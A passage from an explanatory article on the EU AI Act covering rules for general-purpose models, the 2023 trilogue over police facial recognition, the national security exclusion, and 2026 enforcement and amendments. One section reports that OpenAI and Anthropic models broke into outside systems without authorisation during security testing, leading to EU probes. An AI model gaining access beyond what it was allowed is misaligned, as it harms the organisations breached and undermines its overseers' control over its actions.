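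| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, enforceable from August 2026 |

Parliament won the dispute that nearly stopped the law, over whether it should bind model developers at all. The Act goes further than Parliament's text on training content. Parliament's largest loss was the duty on every provider to reduce risks, and the Observatory has a point here. A model below the threshold can discriminate against job applicants, and its developer has no duty under the GPAI rules to look for the problem.

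But in October, before the three governments circulated their non-paper, Parliament had already given up on identical duties for every model. Comparing the Act with Spain's October proposal is a fairer way to judge what the governments' resistance achieved. The Act drops the outside red-teaming and independent audits that Spain wanted for the most powerful models, and lets providers do the testing themselves. It also drops Spain's separate category for widely used systems, though a trace of it remains in the designation criteria. These changes look like concessions to France, Germany and Italy, although the talks were closed and other governments may have wanted the same things.

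The Observatory also wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold. Epoch AI later published estimates that contradict this, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 and Mistral Large, which the French company had released that February, at 1.1 × 10^25. The Mistral figure is rough, but it suggests that the heavier duties could reach a European start-up almost immediately. Mistral's Arthur Mensch was by then calling the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine". Their satisfaction may mean that their lobbying worked or that they had exaggerated the burden.

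### From deal to law

The deal nearly failed again in January 2024. After the full text leaked, France sought to reopen the talks and Germany pushed for terms more favourable to business, according to Politico reporting summarised by Pinsent Masons. Their main concern was transparency for GPAI models. Italy and Austria reportedly leaned the same way, which would have given the group the four states needed to block the law. An unnamed EU official told Politico that other member states did not share the French, German and Italian view.

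The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The EU published the Act on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August. The duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later.

Work on the code of practice began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and universities, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. The finished code appeared in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties took effect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is the best-known company that did not sign. The Commission has said it will place more trust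 in signatories, while other providers can expect more requests for information.

### The rules in force

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Its powers over GPAI providers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). France, Germany and Italy had asked for an initial period without sanctions, and in effect they got one. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules did not change these dates, so the GPAI rules, which had almost prevented a deal on the Act, became enforceable well before the high-risk rules at the centre of the Commission's original proposal.

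The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, including its source code, and require a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Businesses that build on a model can also use a dedicated channel to report its provider to the AI Office, which can impose a penalty. A small recruitment company could do this if the model it used was badly documented.

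It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise GPAI models alone.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

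OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported serious incidents that summer. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

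It is uncertain whether the Act covers what happened. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The companies could argue that the Act does not apply, because its definition of a GPAI model excludes models used only for research and development before release. That argument would be much weaker for a model already on the market. But the Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address, and a model that breaks into other companies' systems during a test is a fairly clear example.

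The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

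## Police use of facial recognition and the last day of talks

After the agreement on general-purpose AI on 7 December, one dispute, over real-time remote biometric identification, could still block the law. The technology identifies people at a distance as they pass, usually by comparing faces on live camera footage with photographs of wanted people. Parliament wanted to ban it in public places, but the governments wanted to let their police use it in serious cases.

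### The case for a full ban

To find one face in a crowd, the software has to scan everyone in it, and almost none of them are suspected of anything. People who know that the police can identify them at a demonstration or outside a mosque may stay away, even if the police never misuse the system. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned in 2020 that the technology would mean "the end of anonymity" in public places.

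Facial recognition also makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In the final Act, lawmakers accepted both concerns in recital 32, which *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) quotes. The recital refers to a "feeling of constant surveillance" that discourages people from assembling, and to errors that vary with age, ethnicity, race, sex and disability. It adds that live use leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result.

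Parliament's ban would have covered everyone, including shops and stadium operators, because a private company's cameras can have the same effects as police cameras. The ban in the Act covers only law enforcement. García Majado finds this inconsistent, since the reasons given in the recital apply equally outside law enforcement.

### The case for exceptions

A full ban has no exception for emergencies, so police with a photograph of a kidnapped child or a suspected bomber would have to rely on officers watching screens, even if software could find the person faster. Governments could also point out that judges already authorise intrusive measures such as phone taps, and can limit a search to a particular person, place and time.

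The governments also argued that the decision was theirs to make, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. In November 2022 France told the other ambassadors that the law's exclusion of security and defence must be maintained "at all costs", according to minutes obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). Eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden and Finland, later supported France.

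Some governments wanted more than a few narrow exceptions. In late November 2023, France, Italy and five other countries pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live scanning. Greece wanted to exclude prisons and border zones from any ban.

Spain's own preference on live facial recognition is unclear. In October 2023, during Spain's presidency, its ambassador called predictive policing (the use of software to predict crime) "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues report that Spain and the Netherlands are the only EU countries that admit to using it.

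Spain, which was supposed to be a neutral chair, therefore had a stake in one of the bans that Parliament wanted. This doesn't show that Spain distorted the talks, because Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland made similar arguments a month later, and any presidency would have had to defend that view. Artigas, who opposed mass surveillance by governments, writes that the Act is unique because it shows the world what Europeans will not accept from AI, even where it is technically possible. But in the trilogue she was negotiating for the governments.

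### The final trilogue

The day before the talks, Artigas told EU ministers that the governments had aligned their positions and had "enough flexibility" to negotiate, as Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) reported. The session began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators worked on foundation models first and did not start on the bans until 6am on Thursday, according to an official who was there.

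The negotiators were exhausted and disagreed strongly about policing. The Council was reportedly pressing Parliament to accept a package "extremely close to the Council position" (IAPP, 2023). Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, called the proposal "an absolute disgrace". The negotiators stopped at 1pm on Thursday, after 22 hours. One person at the talks told Reuters that they needed sleep before they could reassess the texts.

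Negotiators resumed at 9am on Friday 8 December and spent the day on bans, policing and national security. Between technical meetings, the two sides studied proposals in separate rooms, Agence Europe reported. They reached a deal shortly before midnight.

Agence Europe's start and stop times add up to just under 37 hours of talks, excluding the 20-hour break, although the agency itself wrote "more than 37". Social Europe's *The AI Act* gives 36 hours and Artigas gives 38. She also writes that the first 27 hours were uninterrupted, which is hard to reconcile with a stop at 1pm on Thursday.

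### Did Parliament trade policing for the rules on models?

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models and that the Council had the upper hand on security. Parliament may have given ground on security to get its way on models.

The order of the talks partly supports this. By Friday, Parliament had a provisional agreement on models, which it would lose if the law failed. France had lost the argument over models and was leading the push for a broad security exemption, so a concession on the exemption could have made the whole deal easier for France to accept.

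But in its November note to the ambassadors, Spain linked the police exceptions with the bans and the fundamental rights assessment. The governments were also firm on security before the dispute over models began. France made its "at all costs" statement 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2025) traces how protection of fundamental rights changed as the law went through the institutions. She finds that Parliament succeeded in strengthening that protection overall, but that the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. She attributes the Council's influence to member states' reluctance to give the EU authority in these areas. That reluctance would explain Friday's result even if negotiators made no trade over AI models.

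The agreement on AI models probably made Parliament less willing to let the law fail over policing. There is better evidence that Parliament and the governments traded concessions within the subjects discussed on Friday, with Parliament getting more bans and safeguards and the governments getting their exceptions.

### When police may scan a crowd

Article 5 of the Act bans live identification by police in public places, except for three purposes. The adopted wording is close to what the Council announced after the talks in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023):

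| Purpose | Announced in December 2023 | Article 5 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Victims of certain crimes | Specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons |
| Preventing harm | Genuine, present or foreseeable threats, such as terrorist attacks | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety; a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable |
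| Finding suspects | People suspected of the most serious crimes | People suspected of one of 16 listed types of crime |

The third purpose is broader than the announcement suggested. Its 16 types of crime include environmental crime as well as terrorism, murder and rape. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* requires the crime to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, and many offences do. Still, the list is half as long as the one in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have allowed live scanning for 32 types of crime.

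Suppose someone has abducted a seven-year-old girl and may be taking her through a city's main station. The police have her photograph and want to compare it with the face of everyone who passes the cameras.

Police can scan faces in a station only if a national law allows it, even in an urgent case. Article 5 of the AI Act does not itself authorise any scanning, and a member state can permit fewer uses than the Act does, or none.

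If there is such a law, the search clearly fits the first purpose. The police must have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. They also need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority may approve only what is strictly necessary, which here might mean one child, one station and the next 12 hours.

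Waiting for a judge could take too long in an emergency, so the police can start using facial recognition at once if they request authorisation within 24 hours. They can also register the system later, but the Act makes no similar allowance for the rights assessment, so a force needs to have one ready in advance. If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Even with authorisation, they cannot make a decision that harms someone based on the software's match alone.

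Searching for one child produces far fewer false alarms than searching for many people at once. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly matches two different faces once in every million comparisons. Searching with one photograph would produce an average of 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1 false alarms a day, or one every ten days, while searching with 1,000 photographs would produce about 100 a day. The error rate could be higher for a child, since age is one of the sources of error listed in the recital.

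The search for one girl still scans all 100,000 people, which was Parliament's objection. Parliament's text would have barred the police from scanning live but let them search the station's recorded footage with a judge's authorisation, because a serious crime had already taken place. They could still have used facial recognition, but later, and a delay of a few hours could be disastrous in an abduction. The governments have the better argument in this case, though it is less clear that police will keep to cases like it.

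Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, police may use live facial recognition only in narrow circumstances. They may not use it to identify a shoplifter, for example, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

### The other bans and their limits

The Commission had proposed four bans, on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and live identification by police. García Majado writes that Parliament's amendments led to four more, while the Council proposed none.

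Parliament's clearest success was the ban on building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It has no exception for the police. The other three are weaker than Parliament wanted:

- **Emotion recognition.** The Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, such as detecting that a driver is falling asleep. Parliament also wanted to ban it for police and at borders.
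- **Sorting people by sensitive traits.** The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The wording of *Article 5* leaves out the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets and categorisation in law enforcement. France had argued that police must be able to search for violent extremists by, for example, a badge that expresses a political opinion.
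- **Predictive policing.** Parliament's ban would have covered predictions based on a person's location or past offences. The Act bans only predictions about individuals that rely solely on profiling or personality traits.

The limit on emotion recognition is particularly hard to justify. Legislators justified the ban by saying that the technology is unreliable and that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. García Majado points out that police and border authorities have even more power over people, and the technology is no more reliable when they use it.

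Searches of recorded footage have looser rules than live scanning, and the list of 16 crimes does not apply to them. Police looking for a particular suspect need authorisation but can request it up to 48 hours after they start. They do not need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the crime. They may not search footage in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. The Act treats identification after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a few minutes. It does not define how short the delay must be.

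### The national security exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor does the work. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues. They warn that police could cite national security to justify monitoring climate protests.

The governments were right that national security is mainly their responsibility, but that does not determine how much the exclusion covers. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, interpreted EU court rulings from 2020 and 2022 to mean that private companies that help with national security remain subject to EU law, and that states must justify any exception. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expected the Act's exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions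 and other laws still protect people.

EDRi had campaigned against the national security exclusion, but its *One year of the AI Act* welcomed the Commission's guidelines, saying they closed a "dangerous loophole" in what counts as national security. The risk of abuse is therefore probably smaller than it looked in 2023, though a court could interpret the law differently from the Commission.

Many rights groups still thought Parliament had accepted too little. A coalition concluded in Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) that the law did not live up to its promise. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually begins only after a violation. Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, responded to such doubts on the night of the deal by saying the law would put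 "rights and freedoms" at the heart of AI's development. The official who described the 6am start also considered independent authorisation an achievement. This safeguard partly addresses van Brakel's concern, because outside emergencies a judge must decide before live scanning begins.

### Italy and Germany allow live scanning

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and governments have continued to argue for more freedom. In January 2026, 23 member states backed an Irish-led letter asking that the Commission's guidelines not undermine law enforcement (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*).

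Italy's draft decree went further than the three exceptions. It would have let the authorities collect biometric data from people passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case of a crime. The government argued that biometric processing would begin only after somebody had committed an offence. Magenta (2026) reports in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* that Italy's data protection authority considered the range of places too broad, and that a Commission spokesperson reminded Italy of the ban. Benifei said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data, against the spirit of the law he had negotiated.

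The final decree added checks by both a prosecutor and a judge and banned a permanent biometric archive, according to Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026). That ban alone does not rule out keeping data for seven days. Live identification with judicial authorisation became possible on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

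Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, voted in July 2026 to let the federal police use live facial recognition at railway stations and other places under their control. They may use it only in special situations of danger, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundestag und Bundesrat* (2026) reported that a problem with that vote forced a second one on 25 September, when the law got the required majority and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, also agreed. The search for the abducted girl would be a realistic test of the German law.

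### The 2026 amendments

In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments postponing the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products. *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) notes that the delay affects tools that help decide who gets a job, a public benefit, a loan or a migration permit. It also appears to postpone the rules on searching recorded footage, which EDRi, in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, had expected to apply from around mid-2026. The Commission argued that companies needed relief and legal certainty while technical standards were unfinished.

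The same amendments added two bans that Spain proposed in January 2026, after Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated nude images of women and minors. The bans cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. France supported the proposal, according to the Spanish government's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026).

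EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepted that the new bans were meant to address real harms, but criticised lawmakers for rushing them and for bypassing the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of bans. Spain no longer held the presidency and could argue openly for what it wanted. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.
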